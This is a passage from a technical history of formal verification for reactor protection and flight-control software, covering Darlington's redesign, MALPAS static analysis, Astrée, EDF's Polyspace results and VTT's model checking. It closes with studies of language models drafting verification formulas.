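The redesign took up much of the 1990s. Ontario Hydro and AECL first wrote a standard whose first principle required engineers to document the software's behaviour with mathematical functions. They kept the regulator informed as they wrote the detailed procedures, and Parnas, whose advice they had once refused, was a consultant.

This time the requirements were formal from the start. SDS1 had 84 monitored quantities as inputs and 27 controlled quantities as outputs. The verifiers also split the work into smaller steps, comparing the design with the requirements and then the code with the design. In 1989 they had to get from the code almost all the way back to the requirements in one step.

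Several design rules made the proofs easier:

- **Likely changes stay in one place.** The team listed the changes that it expected and confined each one to a single module where it could. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, report that it took about two years to turn this well-known principle into a working procedure.
- **Constants have ranges.** Engineers proved a function correct for every value of a constant within a range. If the plant later needs a different value inside that range, the proof still holds.
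- **Each routine reads all its inputs first, then calculates, then writes its outputs.** Suppose a routine does one thing if a timer is at 100 or more and another if it is below 100, and reads the timer separately for each test. The first reading could be 99 and the second 100, so that neither test succeeds. A table would show that one of the two actions always happens, because it treats the timer as a single value. Reading the timer once removes the conflict.
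- **The safe result always has the same place in the table.** In the design tables it was in the right-most column. This helped programmers to arrange the code so that a hardware fault would be likely to lead to a safe state.

The engineers also had to make the tables easier to read. Specialists in reactor operation had found the 1989 versions, with their special brackets and symbols, nearly unreadable. Wassyng and Lawford say that removing the symbols and turning the tables sideways to read from left to right made a great difference.

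SDS1 ran on old computers, and the only compiler available for them was for FORTRAN 66, which limited names to six characters. The finished program had about 40,000 lines including comments. Verifiers wrote a program function table from the code without looking at the design, then compared the table with the design. This was the technique used in 1989, but it had become "remarkably straightforward" because the programmers had written most of the code from tables.

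Software tools took over much of the comparison between requirements and design. They extracted the tables from the project's word-processor documents and turned them into statements for the theorem prover PVS. Lawford and Wassyng report that the team proved about 70% of the more than 200 blocks this way. The verifiers used careful arguments on paper for the other blocks, which depended on timing or on the order in which the program ran its parts. They also handled tolerances and rounding in the computer's arithmetic by hand.

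After a change to the requirements or design, the team could rerun all the PVS proofs overnight, and the proofs that failed showed where the change mattered. This largely answered the AECB's 1990 objection, at least for the blocks that PVS could handle.

Using PVS did not save labour the first time, because the team repeated every tool-checked proof by hand so that no result depended on PVS alone. The AECB agreed to the process in advance and then examined one slice of the finished system in detail, whereas before it had re-proved large parts of the work itself. The developers could not know which slice it would choose.

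Formal requirements did not prevent every misunderstanding. The requirements specified how quickly the software had to respond to each measurement, but did not make clear whether this applied to calculations that used only earlier results. One group concluded that these calculations could be delayed by any amount, while another concluded that they could not be delayed at all. The designers produced something significantly different from what the verifiers expected, and each group cited the precision of the mathematics in its own favour. In another case, nobody could find the reason for a decision made fifteen to twenty years earlier, and the team added a requirement that later caused problems.

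### Was the late proof the mistake?

Lawford and Wassyng blame the difficulty and cost of the first project on its timing. They think any formal method would have been hard to apply to software whose developers had not planned for verification. Neither is a neutral source, because both were consultants to the utility and helped develop the methods they recommend. Wassyng consulted from 1989 to 2002, starting with a six-week contract for the original inspection that stretched to nearly ten months. Lawford consulted in 1997 and 1998.

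Others support them in part. Parnas said at the time that restructuring the code first would have made the verification quicker and cheaper. Taylor also thought Ontario Hydro should have rewritten the code, though he suspected it might not have known how. The utility disagreed, and so did Leveson, who did not think the lack of information hiding had caused the difficulty.

Craigen and colleagues explain the cost differently, attributing most of it to the manual proofs and to learning a new method on the job. They believed that theorem provers of the time could have done much of the proof work. If they are right, better tools would have made even a proof done after the code was written much cheaper.

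The redesign cannot settle the question, because several things changed at once. The engineers now had a better program structure, formal requirements, a theorem prover, an agreed standard and several years' experience. Lawford and Wassyng do not give a total cost for the redesign, so it is unclear whether the second project was cheaper overall. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that software designed for proof is cheaper to verify again after a change. Information hiding, ranges for constants and the overnight reruns all help with this, and the original software had none of them.

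The proof also cost more because the utility began it late, with the station nearly ready to run, and each month of checking added C$20 million in interest. A design that the AECB could review in 1985 would have avoided much of that cost, even if the proofs had taken just as long.

### The shutdown systems since then

In 2011 Wassyng and colleagues wrote that the method had held up over time and that AECL used most of it too. They also named newer tools they would add, including model checkers and programs that check a theorem prover's output, which could replace the duplicate proofs done by hand.

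The station's owner, now called Ontario Power Generation, began a ten-year refurbishment of all four reactors in 2016, according to World Nuclear Association's *Darlington Nuclear Refurbishment Project update* (2024). The work includes a replacement for SDS2. L3Harris' *CANDU Plant Computer Systems* (2024) describes how the company designed and tested the hardware and delivered new trip computers for SDS2, along with new display and test computers for both shutdown systems. Engineers can keep the tables of requirements if the plant's limits stay the same. But a new processor usually needs a new compiler and new code for its sensors and outputs, and engineers have to verify those parts again.

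## Static analysis of program text at Sizewell B, Hinkley Point C and Airbus

At Darlington, people worked out by hand what each routine did, and a tired verifier could misread a line. Static analysis uses software tools to do this work. Some tools compare a program with a specification of what it should compute, and analysts used this approach on the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. Others need no specification and prove that certain errors, such as division by zero, cannot occur. Airbus has used a tool of the second kind on flight-control software.

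### How MALPAS compares code with a specification

MALPAS, the Malvern Program Analysis Suite, came from a British military research laboratory in Malvern. Its five analysers all read a single language, Intermediate Language (IL), so programs in other languages have to be translated into IL first, by a translator program or by hand. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020), the advantage of this arrangement is that the analysers work for almost any programming language.

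Take a small routine that receives pressures *p1* and *p2* from two sensors. The flags *ok1* and *ok2* are true while the sensors are healthy. The routine is meant to pick the higher healthy reading and compare it with the limit:

```
if ok1 then r := p1
if ok2 and p2 > r then r := p2
trip := (r >= 2385)
```

The control flow analyser checks the program's structure, for example for code that no path can reach. The data use analyser would flag *r*, because if sensor 1 has failed, the second line reads *r* before it has a value. The information flow analyser lists the inputs that can affect each output. Here *trip* depends on both pressures and both flags, as it should. If the list also included a setting for the operator's display, someone would have to explain why *trip* depends on it.

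Suppose the programmer deals with the flagged variable by setting *r* to 0 at the start. The semantic analyser then follows every path through the code, using symbols in place of numbers. For each path it works out the condition for taking that path and the effect on the data:

| Condition | Final value of *r* | Trip signal |
|---|---|---|
| *ok1*, and also *ok2* with *p2* > *p1* | *p2* | on if *p2* ≥ 2385 |
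| *ok1*, otherwise | *p1* | on if *p1* ≥ 2385 |
| not *ok1*, but *ok2* with *p2* > 0 | *p2* | on if *p2* ≥ 2385 |
| not *ok1*, otherwise | 0 | off |

This is much the same as the program function tables that the Darlington team wrote by hand.

The compliance analyser also needs a specification. The precondition states what must be true when the routine starts, such as pressures being between 0 and 3500, and the postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. Here, the postcondition is that *trip* is on exactly when a healthy sensor reads 2385 or more, or when both sensors have failed. The analyser compares the specification with the code's behaviour and reports the one case where they differ. When both sensors have failed, *r* is still 0 and the code leaves the trip off. The programmer's repair passed the data use analyser but introduced this missed trip, which no test with a working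 sensor would reveal.

Loops need extra work because a loop that can run any number of times has an unlimited number of paths. The analyst supplies a condition that should be true on every pass, and the tool checks that each pass preserves it.

### Translating a real program

The analysers work on the translated program, so a mistake in the translation can hide a fault in the original. Hayman (1989), in *An Analysis of Ordnance Software Using the MALPAS Tools*, describes how this can happen. Working at an Australian defence laboratory, he analysed a small assembly-language program that controlled an electronic delay fuse for explosives. He had no automatic translator, so he wrote an IL procedure for each type of machine instruction and replaced each instruction with a call to the matching procedure.

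He then had to decide how to represent the processor's 224 bytes of data memory. A single array would have been closest to the real machine, but the information flow analyser would then have reported only that "Memory depends on Memory". He used separate variables instead, which gave useful results. However, assembly code can reach a variable indirectly, through an address held in a register, and the translator may then not detect that two instructions affect the same variable. The fuse program contained code of this kind, so Hayman had to take extra care.

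IL could not express some of the program's behaviour. A delay loop changes no data, so static analysis shows no effect. Hayman gave such routines an artificial output that recorded whether they had succeeded. His biggest problem was probably interrupts, which are signals that make the processor break off and run another piece of code. An interrupt can generally arrive between any two instructions and change anything in memory. Hayman could analyse this program only because its author had given the interrupt code its own registers and variables.

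The analysis found two significant safety flaws, one in the device's software and one in its specification. Comparing the software with the specification can reveal errors in either, but a mismatch does not show which is wrong.

### Sizewell B

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was the first in Britain to rely on software. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* describes four separate channels, called guardlines, with Intel 8086 processors and programs stored in memory chips. The software repeats one loop with fixed timing, in which it receives data, processes them, checks the results, sets the outputs and sends data on. A fixed loop is easier to analyse than a program that can be interrupted at any moment.

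The software had about 100,000 lines, several times as many as at Darlington, mostly in PL/M, a language that Intel designed for its microprocessors. The individual functions were not very complicated. Welbourne estimates in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that about 80 ordinary logic diagrams can represent the input and actuation logic for such a reactor. But the Sizewell B system had to respond to every fault considered in the station's design. It also combined several measurements to calculate some trip conditions, such as how close the fuel was to losing its cooling because of boiling.

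British regulators had learned from the Canadian experience and from military software. Welbourne reports that they required document and code reviews, independent assessment, code analysis, tests with randomly generated plant conditions, and evidence that the program in the chips matched the source code. He puts the total effort at 250 person-years. His former employer, the engineering company NNC, had helped make the case to the regulators.

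Analysts used MALPAS to check the code of the Sizewell B primary protection system. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) calls the analysis "retrospective" because it was done after the code was written, as in the first Darlington project. The specification was in English, so analysts had to write preconditions and postconditions before the compliance analyser could check the code against it. An analyst who misread the English could write a postcondition that the code satisfied but the plant's engineers had never intended.

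Welbourne cites informal reports that defects found in very high-integrity software after handover come about equally from the requirements and the implementation. If so, even a perfect comparison of code with specification would prevent only about half of them. He asks for more careful investigation.

The other unusual part of the work was a largely automated check that removed the need to trust the compiler, which the Darlington proofs had relied on. Pavey and Winsborrow (1993) describe it in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents*. Engineers read the machine code back from the memory chips and translated it into IL, and MALPAS checked it against the source code, which served as the specification. A compiler error that changed what a routine computed would appear as a mismatch, as would an error in loading the program into the chips. The analysts still had to trust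 MALPAS, the translation into IL and the processor.

### Hinkley Point C

Two reactors are under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, the next British nuclear station. In April 2020, the engineering company Atkins announced that it would independently assess their protection software with MALPAS, to which it holds exclusive rights (Atkins, 2020). It said the assessment was necessary before fuel loading and would be the largest formal proof yet done with MALPAS. The work was to begin with a trial analysis to settle the methods. MALPAS was well established, having also been used at Temelín in the Czech Republic, but the Hinkley Point C system was much newer and larger.

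There seems to be no public result of the analysis as of October 2026. In March 2024, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visited a test bay in Erlangen, Germany, where the supplier Framatome was testing the protection system's functions. ONR (2024) reports that the software version was effectively the one to be delivered to the site, and that the test arrangements needed no formal action. The inspection summary covers testing and does not mention MALPAS. By November 2025 the first instrumentation and control cabinets were on site, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026), but these were for electrical distribution and the non-nuclear part of the plant.

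### Proving that a program cannot overflow

Overflow and division by zero are errors in almost any program, so a tool can look for them without a specification of what the program should do. Abstract interpretation, which over-estimates the set of values a program can produce, can prove that no such error will occur. The simplest version represents each variable by an interval that contains all its possible values.

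Suppose a sensor's converter delivers a count from 0 to 4095, and the program multiplies it by 16 and stores the result in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32767. The analyser multiplies both ends of the interval [0, 4095] by 16, gets [0, 65520], and raises an alarm. The alarm is justified because every count from 2048 upwards overflows.

The analyser has a rule like this for each operation. For addition and subtraction, the rules are:

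[*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]

[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

Each rule gives an interval that contains every result the operation can produce. If the final interval contains no value that would cause an error, that error cannot occur.

Now suppose that the programmer removes the overflow by adding a line before the multiplication:

```
if count > 2047 then count := 2047
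```

If the condition is true, the count is set to 2047. If it is false, the count was already in [0, 2047]. Where the two paths meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both, which is [0, 2047]. Multiplying by 16 gives at most 32,752, so the analyser has proved the overflow cannot happen. But if the sensor covers 0 to 3500 psig, a count of 2047 corresponds to about 1750 psig. The program now treats every higher pressure as 1750 psig, so the channel can never vote for a trip at 2385 psig. A clean result from this sort of analysis means only that the program is free of the listed errors.

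Loops again need special treatment, because calculating ranges one pass at a time would never finish for some loops. Suppose a counter *i* starts at 0 and increases by 1 while it is below 100. The first passes give the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1] and [0, 2]. As the upper end keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity, a step called widening. It then applies the loop's own condition, which limits *i* to at most 99 inside the loop. Adding 1 gives at most 100, and further passes do not change this bound, so the analyser finds the right limit in a few steps.

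### False alarms and the Airbus result

Intervals do not record how variables are related. Suppose *x* is between 0 and 10, and a program calculates 1/(*x* − *x* + 1). The divisor is always 1. But the subtraction rule allows the two occurrences of *x* to have different values, and gives [0, 10] − [0, 10] = [−10, 10]. Adding 1 gives [−9, 11], which includes 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that can never happen.

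Real programs often compute the equivalent of *x* − *x* by copying *x* into another variable, *y*, and later subtracting one from the other. The analyser can avoid the false alarm by tracking the differences between variables as well as their individual ranges. If it calculates that *y* − *x* is 0, it finds that the divisor is 1 and raises no alarm. This tracking takes more time and memory, because a program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs. Analysers therefore track such relations only within small groups of variables where this seems necessary.

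Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed Astrée, an analyser for C programs, at the École normale supérieure in Paris. An earlier version of their analyser raised about 1,200 false alarms on a flight-control program of 132,000 lines. If an engineer needs an hour to examine each alarm, that many take about thirty working weeks, and a tired engineer may dismiss a real error among them. The developers studied the causes and added more precise methods for the patterns they found, which cut the number of alarms to 11. One of these methods handles digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining new readings with earlier results. An analysis that tracks only the interval in which each value lies can suggest that a filter's output grows without limit even when it stays within a narrow range.

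The developers of Astrée reported that by November 2003 it had analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 in 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC, and had proved it free of run-time errors with no false alarms. Airbus then used the tool on the A380's flight-control software before that aircraft first flew in 2005.

This was a remarkable result for a program of that size, though it depended on the kind of program. Flight-control code of this sort repeats a fixed cycle, has no recursion (routines that call themselves) and never requests extra memory while running. Astrée's designers built it for such code, and the same precision would be much harder to achieve for a program such as a web browser. The proof also does not cover whether the aircraft responds correctly to its pilot.

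### What EDF found in certified software

EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, checks its suppliers' code with a set of commercial tools called Polyspace. *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, a page published by the tools' vendor, MathWorks, describes how EDF chooses between them according to the importance of the software. For systems in safety class 2, EDF typically uses Polyspace Bug Finder, which searches for likely faults without trying to cover every case. For class 1, the most important, it adds Polyspace Code Prover, which uses abstract interpretation to prove that run-time errors are absent. These checks are part of the independent checking that British regulators expect beyond the supplier's own good practice. EDF also uses the tools at its older stations, where the original hardware instruments are no longer available and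 their replacements contain software.

MathWorks cites a recent project in which EDF "demonstrated" a density of 0.07 defects per thousand lines of code. Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, reports the same density for a case study and shows how it was derived. Stroud, who works for the British safety consultancy Adelard, presented the study in May 2026 to an International Federation for Information Processing working group on dependable computing. Adelard's *Workshop at SSS’26* describes his static analysis work as a collaboration with EDF, so the two figures probably refer to the same project.

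The software in the study ran the input and output modules of a widely used industrial control system. Stroud's talk was about software already certified for safety. Even at the second of the four standard safety integrity levels, a continuously operating system may have at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or roughly a century. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a fault that causes failures so rarely.

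Bug Finder produced 2,462 findings. The analysts judged 95 of them significant, merged these into 13 issues, and concluded that eight of them needed attention. One was a counter that could overflow, and another allowed an invalid request to return arbitrary data. The other six were race conditions, faults that appear only when two activities overlap at the wrong moment.

Eight issues in 120,499 lines is a density of about 0.07 per thousand lines. Stroud compares this with a published judgement that one fault per thousand lines is world class and fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. The true density could be higher, because Bug Finder can miss faults and the analysts had set it to look for only eight categories. Much work remained after the tool had finished, because more than 99% of its original findings had to be discarded or merged. Stroud stresses that this sorting takes skill, and that analysts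 who examine someone else's code need the supplier's help to understand it.

One of his examples is a timer on a processor that handles 16 bits at a time. The clock counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, so the program needs two steps to copy it. Suppose the program copies the lower half when the clock stands at 65,535, the largest value that fits in 16 bits. The clock then ticks to 65,536, which sets its lower half to 0 and its upper half to 1, and the program copies the upper half. The stored time is now 65,536 + 65,535 = 131,071 milliseconds, about 65 seconds ahead of the clock.

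The fault occurs only if the clock ticks during a gap of 100 nanoseconds, at a moment that comes once every 65.5 seconds. Stroud calculates that this will happen about once in 20.8 years if the program reads the clock once a second. In a plant with 60 such devices, it would happen about every four months.

Hayman had proposed three conditions under which interrupt code is safe to analyse separately: it must not read uninitialised variables, must not change variables that the main program also changes, and must finish before the next interrupt. If interrupt code advances the clock in Stroud's example, that code could meet all three, since the main program only reads the clock. The fault is in the timing of that read. Hayman also said that engineers should find every time-critical section by hand and check that interrupts are switched off while it runs. The two-step copy is such a section,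 but in C it looks like an ordinary assignment, `start = clock`, and a reader has to know the processor's width to see the danger.

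## Model checking of reactor control logic

The timer fault in Stroud's example needs two events to coincide within 100 nanoseconds, so testers are very unlikely to see it. Reactor control logic can contain similar faults, which appear only when a signal changes in a particular program cycle or an operator presses a button at the wrong moment. A model checker tries every such combination in a model of the logic. In Finland, the state-owned research company VTT has used model checking on nuclear control systems since 2008.

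### From a diagram to a model

Engineers usually draw this logic as a function block diagram, in which wires connect blocks that each perform a small operation, such as voting, storing a value or delaying a signal. The controller repeats a short cycle in which it reads its inputs, evaluates the blocks and sets its outputs. A state of the model consists of the values of all the inputs, memories and timers in one cycle, and each cycle advances the model by one step.

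*Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) describes how VTT's analysts build the model. Nuclear suppliers use their own block types and may not release the source code, so an analyst first writes a model of each type from its user manual. Every signal carries a value and a flag that shows whether the value is valid. One kind of voting block, for instance, gives "true" if either of its two inputs is true and valid, or if both inputs are invalid. The analyst then copies the diagram into a graphical tool called MODCHK and adds the requirements as formulas. MODCHK passes both to NuSMV, a free model checker that handles only on/off signals and whole numbers, so the analyst has to simplify any measurements.

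NuSMV's search is the only fully automatic part of the process. If it finds a failure, the analyst replays the counterexample on the diagram. The cause is often a mistake in the model or the formula, which the analyst corrects before running the search again. The analyst reports a design issue only if the source documents leave no other explanation.

### Requirements as formulas about time

Ordinary logic describes one state at a time. A requirement such as "the valve opens after the pressure rises" is about a sequence of states, so analysts write it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time. Four of them cover most needs:

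- X *p*, read "next", means that *p* holds one step later.
- G *p*, read "globally", means that *p* holds now and at every step after this one.
- F *p*, read "finally", means that *p* holds already or will hold at some point.
- O *p*, read "once", looks backwards and means that *p* holds now or has held before.

An analyst can now write a formula for each of the two ways a protection system can fail. Let *request* mean that plant conditions call for action, and *response* mean that the system acts:

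G(*request* → *response*)

G(*response* → *request*)

The first formula rules out missed actions, and the second rules out unnecessary ones. Requirements documents often omit the second because it seems too obvious to write down.

If the response may come later than the request, the formulas become:

G(*request* → F *response*)

G(*response* → O *request*)

The F operator sets no deadline, so an analyst who wants a response exactly three cycles later has to write X three times instead. A single genuine request satisfies the O formula permanently, so a needless action a year later would still pass the check. Pakonen and colleagues give a stricter formula that requires a new request since the last response ended.

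Another kind of temporal logic can express that something remains possible. AG EF *p* means that from every reachable state, at least one path leads to a state where *p* is true. If this property fails, the control logic can get stuck, for example with a valve command that nothing can cancel.

### Too many states to list

The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possible states as variables are added. Fifty on/off signals have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion. If each signal also has a validity flag, the number rises to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Timers and stored measurements multiply it further.

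One of VTT's models has 66 trillion reachable states. A program that checked a million states a second would need about two years, but NuSMV takes between 5 and 15 seconds because it works with whole sets of states at once. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD). For example, the set of all combinations of forty on/off sensors in which at least two are on has more than a trillion members. But to decide whether a combination belongs to the set, a program can read the sensors in order and count those that are on, stopping at two. The BDD for this procedure needs fewer than eighty decision points.

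NuSMV starts from the initial states, calculates which states are reachable in one more step, and repeats this until no new states appear, by which point it has covered every reachable state. How long this takes depends more on the structure of the logic than on the number of states. In tests by Pakonen and colleagues, a model with 3 × 10⁵⁹ states took less than two seconds to check, while one with 1.75 × 10²⁰ took more than a minute for some properties.

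Bounded model checking is often faster, but it looks only at sequences of up to *k* steps. Let I be true of initial states, and let T be true of any two states where the first can lead to the second. To look for a failure of G *p*, the tool asks whether any states s₀ to sₖ satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬*p*(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*p*(sₖ)).

A program called a SAT solver searches for a solution, and any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, *p* holds for the first *k* steps, but it could still fail at step *k* + 1.

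In *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (I&C is instrumentation and control), Pakonen (2021) describes a VTT case in which a function should act for one minute as soon as its criterion turns on. If the criterion turns on for an instant and then turns on permanently exactly one minute later, the block that produces the one-minute signal misses the second event, and the function does not act. In a model where each step represents one second, this failure takes about sixty steps to appear, so a search limited to twenty steps would not find it.

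### A set point that stays high

Pakonen (2021), in *Model-checking I&C logics*, gives a simplified version of a more complicated fault. A safety function steers part of the plant towards a target value, called the set point. When the temperature is high, the logic selects a high set point. Once the temperature has returned to normal, the operator should be able to reset the set point to the low value. As a formula:

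G(((ACTUATE ∧ HIGH_SETPOINT ∧ ¬RESET) ∧ X(NORMAL_TEMP ∧ RESET)) → X LOW_SETPOINT)

Suppose that in one cycle the function is active with the high set point and the reset is off, and that in the next cycle the temperature is normal and the reset is on. The formula requires the low set point to be selected in the second cycle.

NuSMV found a sequence in which this did not happen. In its version, the reset came on in exactly the same cycle as the temperature became normal, which is unlikely in practice. The analyst then worked out a more probable route to the same fault:

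1. The function is active with the high set point, and the operator uses the reset while the temperature is still high.
2. The temperature returns to normal. Together with the reset, this switches off an internal signal called ALLOW. With ALLOW off, the logic does not clear the high set point, so it remains selected.

From then on, the high set point clears only if the temperature falls below normal to a low value while the function is still active or has been activated again.

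The operator's early reset is a questionable act, and a tester working from the requirements would have little reason to try it. The fault was also hard to see on paper because the blocks involved were scattered among 56 blocks belonging to several safety functions. The analyst found it while checking a requirement about something else. The model in this case is the one with 66 trillion states. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* presents this and 19 other disguised cases, and hides many of the counterexamples so that readers can look for the faults themselves.

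### What VTT found in Finland

Between 2008 and 2020, VTT found 66 confirmed design issues in three nuclear projects. The Finnish regulator, STUK, commissioned checks of the protection system and related logic at Olkiluoto 3, a new reactor. The utility Fortum commissioned checks of the digital systems replacing older ones at its two Loviisa reactors. Fennovoima asked VTT to check early designs of the safety functions for a planned plant, Hanhikivi 1, before anyone turned them into detailed control logic.

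Pakonen gives these figures, in which one issue can appear in several rows:

| Feature of the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious actuation | 22 | 33% |
| Very exact timing, to within milliseconds | 20 | 30% |
| Improper or badly timed operator actions | 18 | 27% |
| Interaction between several systems | 8 | 12% |
| Output permanently frozen | 5 | 8% |

In *Oops!*, Pakonen classifies the same 66 issues slightly differently, counting 21 that depend on exact timing and 19 that involve operators or maintenance staff.

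Some of the issues could have disabled protection. In one design, a switch let an operator take a channel out of service, and a signal to the other channels then kept them in service. But the signal arrived one cycle later, so if operators turned several switches in the same cycle, all of those channels went out of service together. The formula G ¬(INH_1 ∧ INH_2), which means that channels 1 and 2 are never inhibited together, exposed this flaw. NuSMV took 1.9 seconds to check the 118-block model.

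Another issue caused a spurious actuation. When staff switched on one controller, it stored the current measurement as its set point. Just after a restart, the measurements were invalid and a block supplied zero in their place. If the measurements became valid in the same cycle as the controller was switched on, it stored the zero and then commanded its valve to close. Pakonen and colleagues point out that, to find the issue, a tester would have needed to combine a rare restart with two unrelated events in one cycle, or to know in advance which two of the 73 blocks to study.

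The possible consequences ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. Some issues may be purely theoretical, because the analysts often studied a system without the plant or the other systems around it. In 14 of the 66 cases, the counterexample requires physically unlikely measurements. For example, one function should start when a variable drops below 10 and stop when it drops below 8, but it never starts if the variable jumps from above 10 to below 8 within a single cycle.

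The results led to design changes in Loviisa's reactor trip system and reactor power control system. At Hanhikivi, they revealed ambiguities and contradictory commands while corrections were still cheap.

All these figures come from VTT, which sells model checking as a service. VTT advertises the analysis as "100% exhaustive against the stated requirements", which is accurate only if the model is right. Two of its customers, STUK and Fortum, agree that model checking finds faults that tests miss. STUK calls it "a very effective method to evaluate complex I&C functions", because a test rig can try only a limited number of input and timing combinations. It adds that even harmless defects are evidence of the quality of a supplier's development process. Fortum values finding faults during design, since later changes need internal approval and major changes to safety systems also need the regulator's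 approval.

These customers are not impartial either. *Model-Checking I&C Logics* (2023), another VTT paper, thanks them for helping to promote the method. But STUK has no service to sell, and most of the designs had already been through conventional testing and review before VTT found problems in them. This is good evidence that model checking adds something to those methods. There is less evidence that the benefits justify the cost. Pakonen considers that question long settled, but gives no costs.

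Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), reports a later total of more than a hundred design issues. This total includes issues from railway projects, so it can't be compared directly with the 66. Some of the newer issues were in logic that analysts had thought too complex to check.

### What the model leaves out

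VTT's analysts check how the blocks are connected. They assume that the supplier's code for each block, the compiler and the chips that run the logic work correctly.

Analysts can also write a wrong formula. If it fails, the counterexample usually reveals the mistake. A wrong formula that holds is more dangerous, because nothing draws attention to it. For example, G((*p* ∧ *q*) → *r*) holds whatever the value of *r* if *p* and *q* can never be true together in the model. Pakonen and colleagues warn that a mistake in the model and a mistake in the formula can similarly hide each other. A forgotten property also produces no counterexample.

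The usual analysis also assumes that the hardware never fails, a serious omission for systems meant to keep working after a failure. Earlier attempts to include possible failures of every processor and cable made the search far too slow. Pakonen and Buzhinsky (2019), in *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking*, reduced the problem by considering one failure at a time, because the rule is that no single failure may disable protection.

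One study modelled a partly invented version of a protection system with four identical divisions, each with its own sensors and computers. Because the divisions are identical, it is enough to let one particular division fail and check the voting logic of one healthy division. The model replaces the failed division's signals with arbitrary values, with or without a warning that they are invalid. This covers every way the division could fail, including very unlikely ones. In a second experiment, signals between the computers could also arrive late.

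| What the model includes | Full search with BDDs | Bounded search, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 3 seconds | 98 seconds |
| One failed division | 38 seconds | about 7 hours |
| Delays | no result in 8 hours | 117 seconds |
| One failed division and delays | no result in 8 hours | 138 seconds |

Single failures are manageable, but when delays were added, only the bounded search was still possible. That search can miss any failure after the twentieth step, and it could not check for frozen outputs.

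Pakonen and colleagues then added single failures to 13 models from real projects. This lengthened the average search by at most about 16 seconds for any model. They did not repeat the whole verification, and they found no new design issues, so it is still unclear how often faults of this kind occur in practice. The method also does not cover a fault that affects all four divisions at once.

### Korea, Hungary and CERN

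*Practical applications of model checking*, a 2017 paper on VTT's projects, describes the Finnish nuclear industry as an exception in adopting model checking widely. Nuclear engineers in other countries have also used it.

South Korean researchers developed NuSCR, a notation for nuclear requirements based on the SCR tables described earlier. Yoo, Jee and Cha (2009), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Safety-Critical Software*, report on more than seven years of work with nuclear engineers on reactor protection software. They say such engineers often reject formal methods because there are too many techniques to choose from, the notations look complicated, the tools do not work together, and the results are hard to understand. They therefore built a connected set of tools that engineers could use without knowing the underlying mathematics. They report that engineers and regulatory staff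 found the tools effective and easy to apply, though this is the developers' own account. Korean researchers also used model checking to compare successive revisions of a function block diagram and confirm that they behaved the same.

A Hungarian team checked safety logic built on the same supplier's platform as Olkiluoto 3's protection system. To keep the search small enough, the team limited the inputs to what it considered the most significant failure scenario, which left 46,811 states. The result therefore does not cover other scenarios.

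Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif to check programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that control much industrial machinery. These programs use standard languages, so PLCverif can translate them into a model automatically, which removes one opportunity for human error. It can then simplify the model without affecting the property being checked. VTT, the Finnish research centre, cannot easily automate this translation because nuclear suppliers use their own function blocks.

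### Asking language models to write the formulas

Even when the program is translated automatically, someone must still write the formulas. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Vyatkin (2024), in *Evaluation of visual property specification languages based on practical model-checking experience*, collected 3,923 formulas from nuclear and railway projects and found timing and the order of events particularly difficult.

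Templates can help with much of this. In Pakonen's list, three simple patterns revealed 31 of the 66 Finnish issues: "if *p*, then *q*", "if *p* now and *q* next, then *r* next", and "never *p*". Another approach is to write requirements in restricted English, which NASA's FRET tool turns into formulas. *SemaPLC* (2026), which describes an AI system that has to verify the controller code it writes, cites work connecting PLCverif to FRET.

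Since 2025, several groups have tried using large language models for this work, though not on reactor logic. *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares Claude, ChatGPT and Llama in a system called SpecVerify. It concludes that such models can make formal verification much easier to adopt, but that good documents and human supervision remain critical because the models occasionally misinterpret requirements. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

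In *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2026) propose an AI agent that helps a user write a formula, explain it and check it against the model checker's results. This check resembles what VTT's analysts do when a counterexample exposes a badly written formula. The agent is less likely to help when a formula is wrong but the model satisfies it.

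The danger is greater when AI writes both the program and the formulas used to check it. *PLCWorld* (2026) tests AI-written controller programs on 100 tasks in simulated plants, where the machinery responds to the program and sends sensor readings back to it. One program passed all the AI-generated checks but could not complete its task in the plant. The program and the formulas were based on the same wrong interpretation of a sensor signal, so the checks missed the error. VTT's analysts can also misread a manual, but they are less likely to share the designers' mistake because they do not design the logic they check.

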